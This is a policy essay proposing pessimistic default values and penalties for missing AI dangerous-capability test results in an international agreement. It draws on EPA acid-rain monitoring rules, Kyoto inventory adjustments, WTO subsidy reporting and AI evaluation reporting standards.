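If engineers at the 96% plant had repaired the monitor within 24 hours, the substitute would have been 400 ppm and the plant would have owed no extra allowances. After 24 hours, the higher figure applies to the whole gap, so the 25th hour alone adds about 25 allowances to what the plant owes. A 30-hour gap also lowers the plant's availability by up to a third of a percentage point, so a plant just above a threshold can drop below it before the repair is finished.

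EPA originally proposed to treat availability below 80% as a violation. One commenter wanted EPA to consider unforeseen events beyond a company's control, which would have meant investigating why each monitor had failed. Others suggested using the maximum value instead, and EPA agreed. Under this rule, a plant below 80% would enter the maximum whether it had lost its monitor in a flood or sabotaged it. EPA explained in the Federal Register (1999) that this gave plants a strong incentive to reach 80% without anyone having to evaluate why they fell short.

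A plant can still lower the number with other evidence. Some plants have a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the gas. If a plant can show that its scrubber was working during the gap, it may use a figure based on controlled emissions. In the bottom tier, that figure is the higher of the maximum expected concentration and 1.25 times the highest recent controlled reading. If the maximum expected concentration were 800 ppm and the highest recent controlled reading were 700 ppm, the plant could report 875 ppm instead of 2,000, rebutting much of the presumption without recovering the lost readings.

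The pessimistic value is sometimes the low one. Plants also measure oxygen, and a low oxygen reading usually leads to a higher estimate of emissions, so the schedule for oxygen uses low percentiles and minimum values. An agreement on AI would have to specify for each test whether a high or low score is worse. For example, the pessimistic value would be a high score on a test of nerve-agent chemistry but a low score on a test of whether the model refuses to help.

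### Whether plants kept their monitors running

Missing data became rare. The average availability of sulphur dioxide monitors rose from 94.7% in 1994 to 96.7% in 1995 and 97.2% in 1996, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1998). *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) reports that plants used substitutes for less than 3% of 5.32 million hourly records in the second quarter of 1996. EPA's review of substitute data (2021) put the share at 0.6% of operating hours for 2015–19, and 0.9% for sulphur dioxide. By 2020 the median availability of sulphur dioxide monitors was 99.8%, according to a separate EPA review (2021).

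EPA took the high availability figures of the 1990s as a sign that the incentive was strong enough. They are weak evidence of the schedule's effect, because every plant was subject to it, leaving no comparison group. Monitors for nitrogen oxides offer a rough comparison, since the program had no tradable allowances for those gases. Their availability still rose from 91.8% in 1994 to 94.1% in 1995, slightly more than the rise for sulphur dioxide monitors. That looks more like the result of operators learning to run new equipment than of companies trying to save allowances.

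The later figures are even harder to attribute to cost. By the late 2010s, an Acid Rain allowance sold for less than a dollar, so the 400 extra allowances in the worst row of the example would have cost less than $400. Better equipment probably helped, and plants had a separate legal duty to monitor. Still, a schedule of pessimistic values has operated for decades alongside nearly complete reporting, and regulators have applied it to thousands of boilers and turbines without a hearing for each gap.

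Plants regularly used the harsh values. Across all the quantities that EPA reviewed, they substituted data for about 1.1 million hours in 2015–19. About 42% of those hours fell in the class most likely to overstate emissions, though those hours were only about 0.25% of all operating hours.

### Kyoto's version for governments

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied a similar method to states. It capped the greenhouse gas emissions of most developed countries for 2008–12 and required each of them to submit a yearly inventory of emissions by source. If a country left out a source or estimated it badly, Article 5.2 allowed a team of outside experts to calculate an "adjustment". The UN climate convention (UNFCCC)'s *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) contains the parties' detailed rules.

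The experts start with an ordinary estimate. Their preferred method multiplies a standard emission factor, such as the methane from one cow, by a measure of activity, such as the number of cows. If they can't do that, they may extrapolate from the country's earlier figures or, as a last resort, use an average from similar countries. They then multiply by a conservativeness factor:

adjusted estimate = ordinary estimate × conservativeness factor

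The factors for emissions in 2008–12 range from 1.02 for the best-understood sources to 1.37 for the least certain. The factor for methane from livestock digestion is 1.12, so if the experts estimate these emissions at the equivalent of 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, they enter 11.2 million. If the country's only mistake was its count of animals, they replace only the count and use a factor of 1.02.

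The factor for livestock methane falls to 0.89 for the base year, usually 1990. Each country's cap was a percentage of its base-year emissions, so a country gained by overstating them.

These factors are much milder than the top of the power-plant schedule. The parties set them at the 75th percentile of the plausible range, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the true figure is higher. A country whose livestock actually emitted 13 million tonnes would do better by leaving those emissions out and accepting 11.2 million. Counting an unreported score as 39 in the five-score example has the same weakness.

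Other Kyoto rules reduced the temptation. Experts could not adjust a country's estimate in its favour, so they couldn't replace a flawed estimate of 12 million tonnes with 11.2 million. That rule didn't help when a country had submitted no estimate. A companion decision, 15/CMP.1, dealt with the largest omissions. A country failed the reporting requirements if it left out a source that had made up at least 7% of its emissions in the last inventory that included it. It also failed if adjustments raised its total by more than 7% in any year, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20. A country that failed could lose the right to trade emission permits with other countries.

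Suppose a country reports 100 million tonnes and omits its livestock. If the experts add 11.2 million, the country exceeds the 7% limit in a single year. If they add 5.6 million, the country stays within that limit, but four such years add up to 22.4% and exceed the cumulative limit.

The country had several chances to avoid an adjustment. The experts had to send it a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date. The country then had six weeks to respond and could offer revised estimates. The experts had another eight weeks to calculate any adjustments and draft their report, and the country had four weeks to comment on it. If the country still disagreed, the dispute went to the treaty's Compliance Committee. After an adjustment for any of the years 2008–12, the country could still submit a better estimate, as late as with its inventory for 2012. If the experts accepted the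 new estimate, it replaced the adjusted figure. But base-year adjustments became final once the country's cap was set.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the adjustments the experts made. A count would understate the rule's effect anyway, because a country that supplied a revised estimate within the six weeks avoided the adjustment.

Some countries did lose their trading rights. Greece lost them from April to November 2008, and Bulgaria from June 2010 to February 2011. Both cases concerned the national arrangements for compiling inventories, not the size of an adjustment. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins 2015) lists eight countries whose cases the committee's enforcement branch had decided: Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. It's hard to tell how much the adjustments contributed to this enforcement.

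Applying the Kyoto formula also required judgement, because the experts could depart from the standard factor if they thought the result too harsh or too lenient, provided they explained why. Huggins found that the small review teams took on diplomatic work that raised doubts about their consistency. By contrast, a power plant's computer can calculate the American substitute value automatically. An AI agreement would do well to stay close to the American model, because states will press for exceptions wherever the text allows them.

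### A schedule for AI tests

Coverage could take the place of monitor availability. It would be the share of the test runs due in the past 12 months that a state had reported with valid results:

coverage = valid test runs reported ÷ test runs due

Suppose a state must run 40 tests a year on each of its three models, or 120 runs in total, and the practice-network result for the new version of one model is missing. The previous version broke into the network on 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%. The highest rate for any of the state's recent models is 11%, and the highest any party has reported for a comparable model is 19%. Under the agreement, 30% counts as dangerous.

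The schedule below is a proposal. It borrows its thresholds from the power-plant rule, and negotiators would have to set their own.

| Coverage | Runs missing out of 120 | Substitute | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 6 | Previous version's result for the first 30 days, then the state's own worst recent result | 7%, then 11% |
| 90% to below 95% | 7 to 12 | The state's own worst recent result | 11% |
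| 80% to below 90% | 13 to 24 | Worst result any party has reported for a comparable model | 19% |
| Below 80% | 25 or more | Dangerous threshold crossed | 30% or more |

A state that couldn't yet submit a valid result could still get a less pessimistic substitute value by proving a relevant fact, as in the scrubber example. It might prove, for instance, that the model runs only on a sealed network with no outside users. The agreement would need to state the purpose of the substitute values, because some are harsher than the trade rulings on "facts available" might allow.

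Whether data are valid matters as much as whether they are reported. EPA counts an hour towards availability only if the monitor's data are quality-assured, and it requires regular comparisons between each monitor and a reference method. One of its checks is for monitors that consistently read too low. EPA reports that 27% of the 1,023 sulphur dioxide monitors tested for certification between 1993 and 1996 failed that check. An AI test can also understate a model's capabilities if the testers give the model poor tools or too few attempts. A state could reach 100% coverage with 120 weak tests unless an independent laboratory repeated a sample of them and rejected those whose results fell well below its own.

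The percentages also suit large numbers better than small ones. One lost hour barely changes a plant's availability, but a state with one model and ten required tests would drop to 90% after missing one run and to 70% after missing three, so small programmes would need thresholds stated in numbers of runs.

### Where the comparison with emissions fails

A plant can't emit more sulphur than it burns, so its maximum potential concentration is a cautious physical estimate. Nothing comparable limits what a new AI model can do. The computing power used in training gives a rough indication, but models trained with similar amounts can differ widely in ability. A test score has a maximum of 100%, but two models that reach it may differ greatly in ability outside the test. Recording "dangerous threshold crossed" in place of missing data therefore sets a legal ceiling. It determines which precautions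 the owner must take but gives little information about how dangerous the model is.

That ceiling also weakens the incentive to report once a model has reached it. A plant must surrender more allowances for every extra hour at 2,000 ppm, but once a missing test has caused a model to be treated as dangerous, further missing tests on the same model may carry no penalty for its owner. A state whose model did cross the threshold also has no reason to report it, since the model is already presumed to have crossed. Other states would be protected from the model's release but wouldn't learn what it could do. Separate precautions for each kind of danger would preserve some reason to report the other tests.

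Past results are a poorer guide for AI models than for boilers. A plant's last 720 valid hours usually come from the same equipment burning similar fuel, whereas developers build each new model to outperform the last. The previous version's result will therefore tend to understate what the new version can do. Even Kyoto's largest factor, 1.37, would raise the 7% in the example only to 9.6%, while the new version might succeed 20% of the time. For this reason, the proposed schedule allows the previous result for only 30 days. A stricter version would not allow it at all when the developer had used much more computing power or a new training method.

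Some models have no predecessor. The American rule for nitrogen oxides covers a similar case, in which a plant has no valid data for its current operating level. The plant must use the highest reading from the next higher level that has data, or the maximum potential value if no higher level has any. By analogy, the first model of a new kind would start at "dangerous threshold crossed" and move down as results came in. This is cautious, but hard on a state that is building its first large model and has no record of its own to use. A gentler option would be to use averages from similar models, like Kyoto's averages from similar countries, if other states can agree on which models are similar without seeing how the developer trained them.

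A more serious problem is that a state can choose which results to leave out. With 120 runs due, it could omit the six worst and still have 95% coverage. The power-plant rule has the same flaw to a lesser degree. If a scrubber fails for ten hours while the monitor is off, and emissions rise from 400 to 900 ppm, a plant with 96% availability would still report 400. But most monitor failures have nothing to do with emissions, and a company that switches a monitor off to hide a spike risks prosecution. Missing safety tests are much more likely than missing emissions readings to be the ones that somebody had reason to worry about.

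Kyoto's 7% rule suggests a remedy, because it depended on how much an omitted source mattered. An AI agreement could calculate coverage separately for biological weapons, computer attacks and other dangers, and allow no mild substitute value for a few critical tests. A missing result on one of those tests would count as a crossed threshold from the day it was due, even if the state had reported the other 119. How harsh the remaining substitutes should be depends on whether they would lead states to test less, which a later section discusses.

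Time also matters more for AI than it did for Kyoto. The four stages of a Kyoto review add up to 43 weeks, and by then a developer may have replaced the model in question. Kyoto's reviews could be slow because the parties settled their accounts after 2012 and could correct earlier figures, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. A harmless model held back for 43 weeks may also have lost most of its commercial value. The pessimistic value would therefore have to apply immediately, with a review that takes days or weeks. Unlike a power plant, a state that finds this too harsh can leave the agreement, as Canada did when it announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011.

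Coverage also depends on the number of runs due, which outsiders can't easily check. By contrast, they can check a power plant's operating hours against its electricity sales. A state that conceals a whole model removes that model's 40 tests from both the numerator and the denominator, so it can still report 100% coverage. The schedule therefore needs a list of models and required tests that other parties can examine before the results arrive.

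## What a report on every test run would contain

If an agreement only told states to report their "relevant results", a default presumption would have the same problem as the vague American question in the glossy paper dispute. A state could leave safeguards out of its summary, and nobody could call the summary incomplete. If the reporting template has a field for safeguards, the same omission leaves that field empty, and the presumption can apply to it.

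A template also lets drafters decide what to presume about each item if it is missing. They can easily name the worst case for a missing result, but to name it for a missing number of attempts, they have to work out how that number would change what the result means.

### The fields in order

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed template so far, with 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological danger. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting a stricter version.

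A record should begin with the exact model version, because developers often test a version that differs from the one they release. Under STREAM, a developer that tested only a different version has to estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the released version. A product name is not precise enough. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that public sources may list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". An agreement could instead use a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone changes them.

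The next field names the test and the threat it addresses, such as a novice trying to make a known virus. It should also give the scores that would count as alarming and any departure from the usual procedure, because a small departure can hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had published its results before SecureBio recommended the harder version, so it broke no rule, but its readers couldn't see the improvement.

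Readers also need to know who ran the test, since two testers may get different results. Reuel and colleagues compared scores that several organisations had published on the same measure, and found differences above their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Different settings probably explain some of these differences.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers may rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools or let it work for longer. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques raised a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A record should therefore list the prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*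 (2025).

Safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block answers, can also lower a score. The record should list those in force and describe any attempt to get round them. Ideally a state would test with and without safeguards, because someone who steals the model or a clever user may get past them. Removing them doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because removing them damaged the model.

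The record has to state how many tries each score allowed. A model that breaks into a practice network on 7% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so either percentage could be reported as its score. The record also has to state the total number of attempts, which determines how far chance could have affected the result. For 14 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of that uncertainty, runs from about 4% to 11%. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which is close to the 30% that counted as dangerous in the previous section's example.

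A human baseline makes a model's score easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Under STREAM, a developer describes the people it tested, how it recruited them and how much time they had. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison.

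STREAM has no criterion for discarded runs, but an agreement would need a field for them. Suppose a developer runs the 200-attempt test five times on a model with a true success rate of 7% and reports only the lowest result. That result will average about 5% by chance alone. The distortion is larger if the developer tried several sets of tools and dropped the ones that worked best. Developers also discard runs for legitimate reasons, such as a server crash. The record should give the cause, the number of attempts completed and their results, so that readers can judge whether the cause was related to the score.

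### Three standards and the gaps they found

Two other groups have published standards with confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-page summary of a model's tests. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards come from a database of test results collected from public sources.

| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
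| One record covers | One test in a developer's report | One model | One result, linked to details of its test and model |
| Contents | Threat, test design, grading, version, elicitation, safeguards, results, baseline, interpretation | Languages and input types tested, scores with metric and prompting method, safety results, outside risk assessments | 28 fields, including the test's purpose, scoring and known limits, and a link to any preregistration |
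| Who completes it | Developer or tester | Developer | Mostly software |
| Effect of a gap | Lost points | An entry of "N.A" | A visible warning |

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no test has to meet more than 23. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23, and at least one earned full credit for eight of those. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The figures for the best test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No report met the other seven criteria. None included sample questions, a full account of elicitation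 or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their own card for three models. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had reported safety as a single average over six sets of questions, which could hide a bad score on one of them. The researchers found no safety tests for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. In its announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no findings.

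Reuel and colleagues examined a far larger set, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. In 96.5% of cases, the database lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The median test had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. For 98.2% of model-test pairings, only one party had reported a score. On 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%.

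These numbers are less favorable than the ones for STREAM, partly because most of the results concern ordinary abilities such as mathematics, and partly because the software may miss details in long documents. They are therefore a poor guide to how well leading developers report dangerous abilities. Reed and colleagues' count is more useful to negotiators because it suggests that a template could require about two-thirds of STREAM and still ask only for things that at least one company has already published in some form.

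None of these standards attaches a legal consequence to a gap. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades or pass marks because they want to show readers what developers left out, not to enforce a standard. That makes sense for a voluntary scheme, but an agreement with a default presumption can't do the same.

### What developers must already report

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other means, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

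The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes closest to a duty to report every run. Before selling a model, a developer that has signed the code writes a report for the EU's AI Office. The report contains all test results relevant to understanding the model's most serious risks, and explains how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compare with human baselines. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, a developer can't pick five reassuring answers. The developer may black out material only where national security law requires it. It keeps a detailed description of its tests for at least ten years after release, but the public sees at most a summary.

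The code requires developers to explain some omissions. A developer that used no independent tester must justify the decision, and one that doesn't yet have a required detail about an accident must say so in its incident report. But the reporting rules don't specify what the AI Office should presume when a test result is missing. The word "relevant" also lets the developer make the first decision about what to report.

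California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires much less detail. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

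SB 53 is more precise about what a developer removes from a document. It allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer that fails to publish a required document faces a fine, but the law does not direct courts to infer anything about the model. A summary that omits three bad runs may well satisfy the law, unless the omission makes it misleading.

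New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers replaced much of its text with text from California's law. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The act appears to contain no presumption about missing results either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the department could perhaps use to prescribe a standard form.

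### Codes for an empty field

Dhar and colleagues used "N.A" for anything they couldn't find in public documents. The Qwen card has a row of "N.A" under safety, and a reader can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran them and kept the results private. When the researchers couldn't find out how a developer had prompted a model, they entered the score under "alternative prompting", so the card doesn't show whether the method was known.

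Governments solved a similar problem in their greenhouse gas inventories. Under the UN climate convention's reporting guidelines, a country must fill every cell with either a number or a short code called a notation key. Each of the main keys has a natural equivalent among the reason codes for AI tests.

| Climate key | Meaning in an inventory | Reason code for a test run | What the state should supply |
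|---|---|---|---|
| Not occurring | The activity doesn't take place in the country | Not applicable | Proof, such as evidence that a model can't read images |
| Not estimated | The activity may take place, but the country has no figure | Not run | The reason and a date for the run |
| Included elsewhere | Another entry contains the figure | Reported elsewhere | The number of the other record |
| Confidential | A figure would reveal a secret | Withheld as confidential | A statement from an inspector who has seen it |

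AI tests need another code, "inconclusive", for a run that crashed or a model that refused every question. The state would supply the log.

Climate negotiators also limited the use of "not estimated", the most convenient key. Under guidelines adopted in 2013, a developed country may use it for a source on grounds of size only if the source's likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total and no more than 500,000 tonnes. All such sources together must stay below 0.1% of the total. Once a country has reported a figure for a source, it has to keep reporting one. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a state from running the practice-network test on one version of a model and writing "not run" for the next.

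A reason code shouldn't lift the default presumption by itself. A state that writes "not run" admits the result is missing, and the substitute value should apply until it runs the test. "Not applicable" is more tempting to abuse, because it removes the run from the total due. Suppose a state owes 120 runs and reports 108, which is 90% coverage. If it can label seven of the missing 12 "not applicable", its coverage rises to 108 out of 113, or 95.6%, and it moves into the mildest tier of the proposed schedule. Other states should be able to challenge a "not applicable" code before it takes effect.

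An agreement could handle secret details almost exactly as McCaslin and colleagues suggest. Under their proposal, a developer may leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body makes a statement about it in the report.

### Registering a run before it starts

A reason code is useful only if other states know that a run was due or took place. Required tests have a deadline, so other states can easily tell when one is missing. But they would not notice if a report left out an extra run that the tester abandoned when the results looked bad.

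Before starting a run, the tester registers it by submitting the model's hash, the name of the test, the settings, the planned number of attempts and the rule for stopping early. The registry records the time and returns the next serial number in the state's sequence. The tester must enter a result or a reason code against that number by a fixed date. If a state's numbers run from 401 to 440 and number 417 has no entry, every other party can see that a planned run was never accounted for. Medical researchers register clinical trials similarly. To protect a secret model, the registry could publish only the serial number and date and keep the other details sealed.

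A tester can also register in advance which scores would count as dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only to reports that state whether the developer chose its thresholds before or after running the test. Preregistration seems rare. The field for preregistration links in Reuel and colleagues' database was empty for every test.

The obvious way to cheat is to run the test privately first and register an "official" run only if the result is good. If the test is a set of questions, an independent body could release a fresh selection only after the tester registers the run. If the test uses a practice network, a government institute could host it on its own computers and see every attempt. Neither method would stop a developer from rehearsing with similar questions of its own, which is one reason to record unofficial runs as well.

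### What counts as one run

Automated tests are harder to divide into separate runs than a test in which chemists spend a week grading a model's answers. Under the EU code, developers should run lighter tests throughout a model's life, for instance each time a set amount of time has passed or training has used a set amount of computing power. If a developer trains a model for 90 days, saves a version every six hours and runs 40 automated tests on each version, it will have 360 versions and 14,400 test runs before the model has any users.

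The definition of a test run has to say what counts as a new version. Checking the model's files isn't enough, because the same files can behave differently with other safeguards, instructions or tools. The safest rule would be that a change to the files, safeguards, instructions, tools, or limits on time and computing starts a new run. Otherwise a tester could combine unlike results. If a model breaks in 30 times out of 100 with good tools and twice out of 100 without tools, reporting both as one run gives 32 out of 200, or 16%, and hides the 30% rate.

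The definition also has to specify when a run ends. A run could start with the first attempt and end when the tester has completed the registered number of attempts. If the tester stops early, it is still a run and the completed attempts count. If a crash interrupts the run, the tester can resume under the same serial number as long as nothing is deleted. These rules stop a tester from splitting one run of 200 attempts into ten runs of 20 and dismissing the worst three as equipment failures.

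Drafters then have to choose which runs to include, and they could require a report on all 14,400. This would cost little because the developer's computers can produce the records automatically, but the records would reveal the training schedule and the model's weekly progress, which companies and governments guard closely. It would also make the coverage formula weaker, since a state could omit 720 runs and still have 95% coverage. Engineers might stop running quick checks if each one could become evidence against them.

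Alternatively, the agreement could cover only designated tests at set times, such as 40 tests on each version that a developer is about to release. People could then read all the results, and each missing run would matter. But a developer could practice on the tests beforehand without reporting those runs, and other states would learn nothing about a dangerous version that the developer used internally and never released.

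The remaining option is to log everything but disclose very little. The developer's test software writes every run to a log, and each day the developer sends the registry a hash of that day's log. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but if anyone later alters or deletes a run, the log will no longer match the hash. Inspectors then pick runs at random and read only those.

The chance of catching an omission depends on where inspectors look. Suppose 20 of the 14,400 logged runs gave results that the developer should have reported but didn't. If inspectors read 300 runs drawn at random from the whole log, they have about a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If all 20 come from five critical tests, which account for 1,800 of the runs, and inspectors draw their 300 from those, the chance rises to about 97%. Sampling can't find a run that never entered the log, so inspectors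 would also need to compare the log with records of the computing power the developer used.

It seems best for states to register and report only designated runs. Only those runs would count toward coverage, and all others would go into sealed logs for sampling. If the result of a quick check crossed a warning level, the developer would have to register a full run on that version within a few days. The EU code already has a milder form of this requirement, since signatories have to deepen their assessment when the results of lighter tests warrant it.

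### A completed record

The record below is invented. It continues the earlier practice-network example, in which the previous version of the model broke in on 7% of its attempts and a rate of 30% counted as dangerous.

| Field | Entry | What to presume if the field is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 418, registered March 3 at 09:10 | The tester knew the result before registering |
| Model version | Model K, version 7, with hash; same files as the version for release | The result belongs to an older version |
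| Test and threat | Practice network B, usual procedure; criminals with little hacking skill | The run doesn't meet any requirement |
| Who ran it | The developer's test team, with a national AI institute observing | The developer ran it alone |
| Effort | Three weeks of preparation; scanning tools; six hours per attempt. Text of prompts: withheld as confidential, inspector's statement 77 | The tester made little effort |
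| Safeguards | Off | They were on |
| Attempts | 200, one try each | The smallest number that fits the result, here 5 |
| Result | 40 break-ins, or 20% (95% interval: 15% to 26%) | The substitute value |
| Human baseline | 12 security professionals with six hours each; 5 broke in | The model matches professionals |
| Discarded runs | 417: server failed after 60 attempts, with 9 break-ins | Each unexplained serial number is a missing run |

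Discarding the run looks innocent, because the model broke in on 9 of 60 attempts, or 15%, which is close to the final result. If it had broken in 30 times before the server failed, other states would want to see the server's logs.

The state withheld its prompts because they would help real attackers. Statement 77 records that a cleared inspector read them and found that they met the agreed standard of effort, and the registry holds a sealed copy. Without that statement, readers would have to presume that the tester made little effort and that the true success rate was above 20%. The ordinary substitute values in the proposed schedule, 11% and 19%, are lower than the result the state has already reported, so the only harsher entry left would be "dangerous threshold crossed". That is a severe penalty for a missing page of prompts, so inspectors would have to be able to read the page and issue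 a statement within days.

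## Penalties for leaving things out

A default presumption only fills an empty field with a bad score. A penalty is a further consequence, which the state still faces if the missing result later turns out to be harmless.

The two rules deal with different omissions. Presuming the worst about missing information removes the benefit of withholding it only when other parties can tell that it is missing. The presumption can't apply to a test run that nobody else knows about, or to a false "not applicable" that nobody challenges. In those cases, a state will weigh the benefit of hiding the information against the risk that someone finds out.

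### How large the penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare expected gains with expected losses. By that reasoning, a penalty for omissions deters only if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from hiding.

Suppose a state secretly runs a test and scores 25 on the five-score scale. Other states don't know about the test, so if it says nothing, they credit it with the average score of 50. It gains 25 points by staying silent. If there is a 20% chance that they find out, the penalty has to be worth more than 25 ÷ 0.2 = 125 points to deter it.

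That figure assumes that the state keeps its 50 even after others discover the omission. If the agreement then requires them to presume the worst, the state's score drops to 0. If p is the chance of detection and L is any further penalty, hiding is worth (1 − p) × 50 − p × L on average. Publishing is worth 25, so hiding is the worse choice once L is above 25 ÷ p − 50.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed without a presumption | Penalty needed if the score drops to 0 |
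|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 125 | 75 |
| 10% | 250 | 200 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 2,450 |

The presumption lowers the necessary penalty by 50 points in every row. That reduction makes the penalty almost unnecessary when the chance of detection is 50%, but it hardly matters when the chance is 1%. For well-hidden runs, better detection would help much more, since raising the chance from 1% to 5% cuts the necessary penalty by 2,000 points.

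Honest states may sometimes pay as well, because a server fails or an official misses a deadline. If r is the chance that a state pays even though it hid nothing, the basic condition becomes

(p − r) × penalty > gain from hiding.

If states that hide information are penalised 20% of the time and honest states 10% of the time, the penalty in the example has to exceed 250 points, compared with 125 if honest states were never penalised. If the two rates are equal, no penalty deters hiding, however large.

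### Subsidy reports at the WTO

Negotiators can protect honest states by putting several steps between an omission and a sanction. First, the state receives a question about the gap, so that it can correct an oversight. If it doesn't answer by a deadline, its silence counts as a refusal. This step was missing from Bosnia's case against Serbia. Another party can also make a counter-notification, which reports something the state should have reported but didn't, and this raises the chance of detection. The state loses a right only after these steps.

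Article 25 of the WTO's subsidies agreement requires each member government to report its subsidies regularly, with their amount, purpose and duration. A government that has none must say so in writing. Any member may question another about a subsidy and, if the other still doesn't report it, may report the subsidy to the WTO's subsidies committee itself. The United States did this in October 2011 for about 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. Such a counter-notification puts the subsidy on record, but the government that failed to report it loses no rights.

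When the committee met on April 30, 2026, 100 members had not submitted their subsidy reports for 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). Reports were also missing from 78 members for 2023 and 80 for 2021, about half of the WTO's 166 members in each case. The WTO acknowledges that compliance "remains low" and is holding a workshop in Geneva for officials from developing countries who prepare the reports.

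WTO members comply better with their other reporting duties than with the duty to report subsidies. Compliance across all WTO notifications reached 78.7% at the end of 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*. That rate may not be strictly comparable with the rate for subsidies, but most of the other duties have no serious penalty either, so the lack of one can't fully explain the poor record on subsidies. Subsidies are hard to count because ministries, provinces and state banks all grant them. A candid report also gives trading partners material for a complaint.

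American officials have complained that many of the missing submissions are "nil notifications", in which a government would state that it has nothing to report. Their absence still does harm, because when governments with no subsidies stay silent, it is harder to tell which other silent governments are hiding some. Untested states have the same effect in Dye's model.

On January 14, 2020, the trade ministers of the European Union, Japan and the United States proposed a penalty for governments that fail to report subsidies. If another WTO member reported the subsidy instead, through a counter-notification, the subsidy would become prohibited unless the government that granted it provided the required information in writing by a set deadline. Under WTO rules, a government must withdraw a prohibited subsidy even if no one has proved that it harms trade. The penalty is harsh because it could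 make a harmless subsidy illegal, but a government could avoid it by providing the information on time.

The ministers named no country, although China's industrial subsidies were the obvious target. In a 2019 paper on WTO reform, China had argued that rich members should set an example with their own reports and that members should improve the quality of their counter-notifications. The United States, the EU, Japan and others had earlier proposed barring persistently late members from chairing WTO bodies and charging them extra dues. In response, India, Cuba and the African members had objected more broadly to penalties for late reporting. They argued that many poor countries needed help because they lacked the staff to report on time.

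The 2020 proposal never became a WTO rule. In practice, members change their agreements by consensus, so any government that expected the penalty to hurt it could block the proposal. Broader reform has stalled too. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported in May that the new chair of the WTO's General Council had found no progress since a failed ministerial conference in Cameroon in March.

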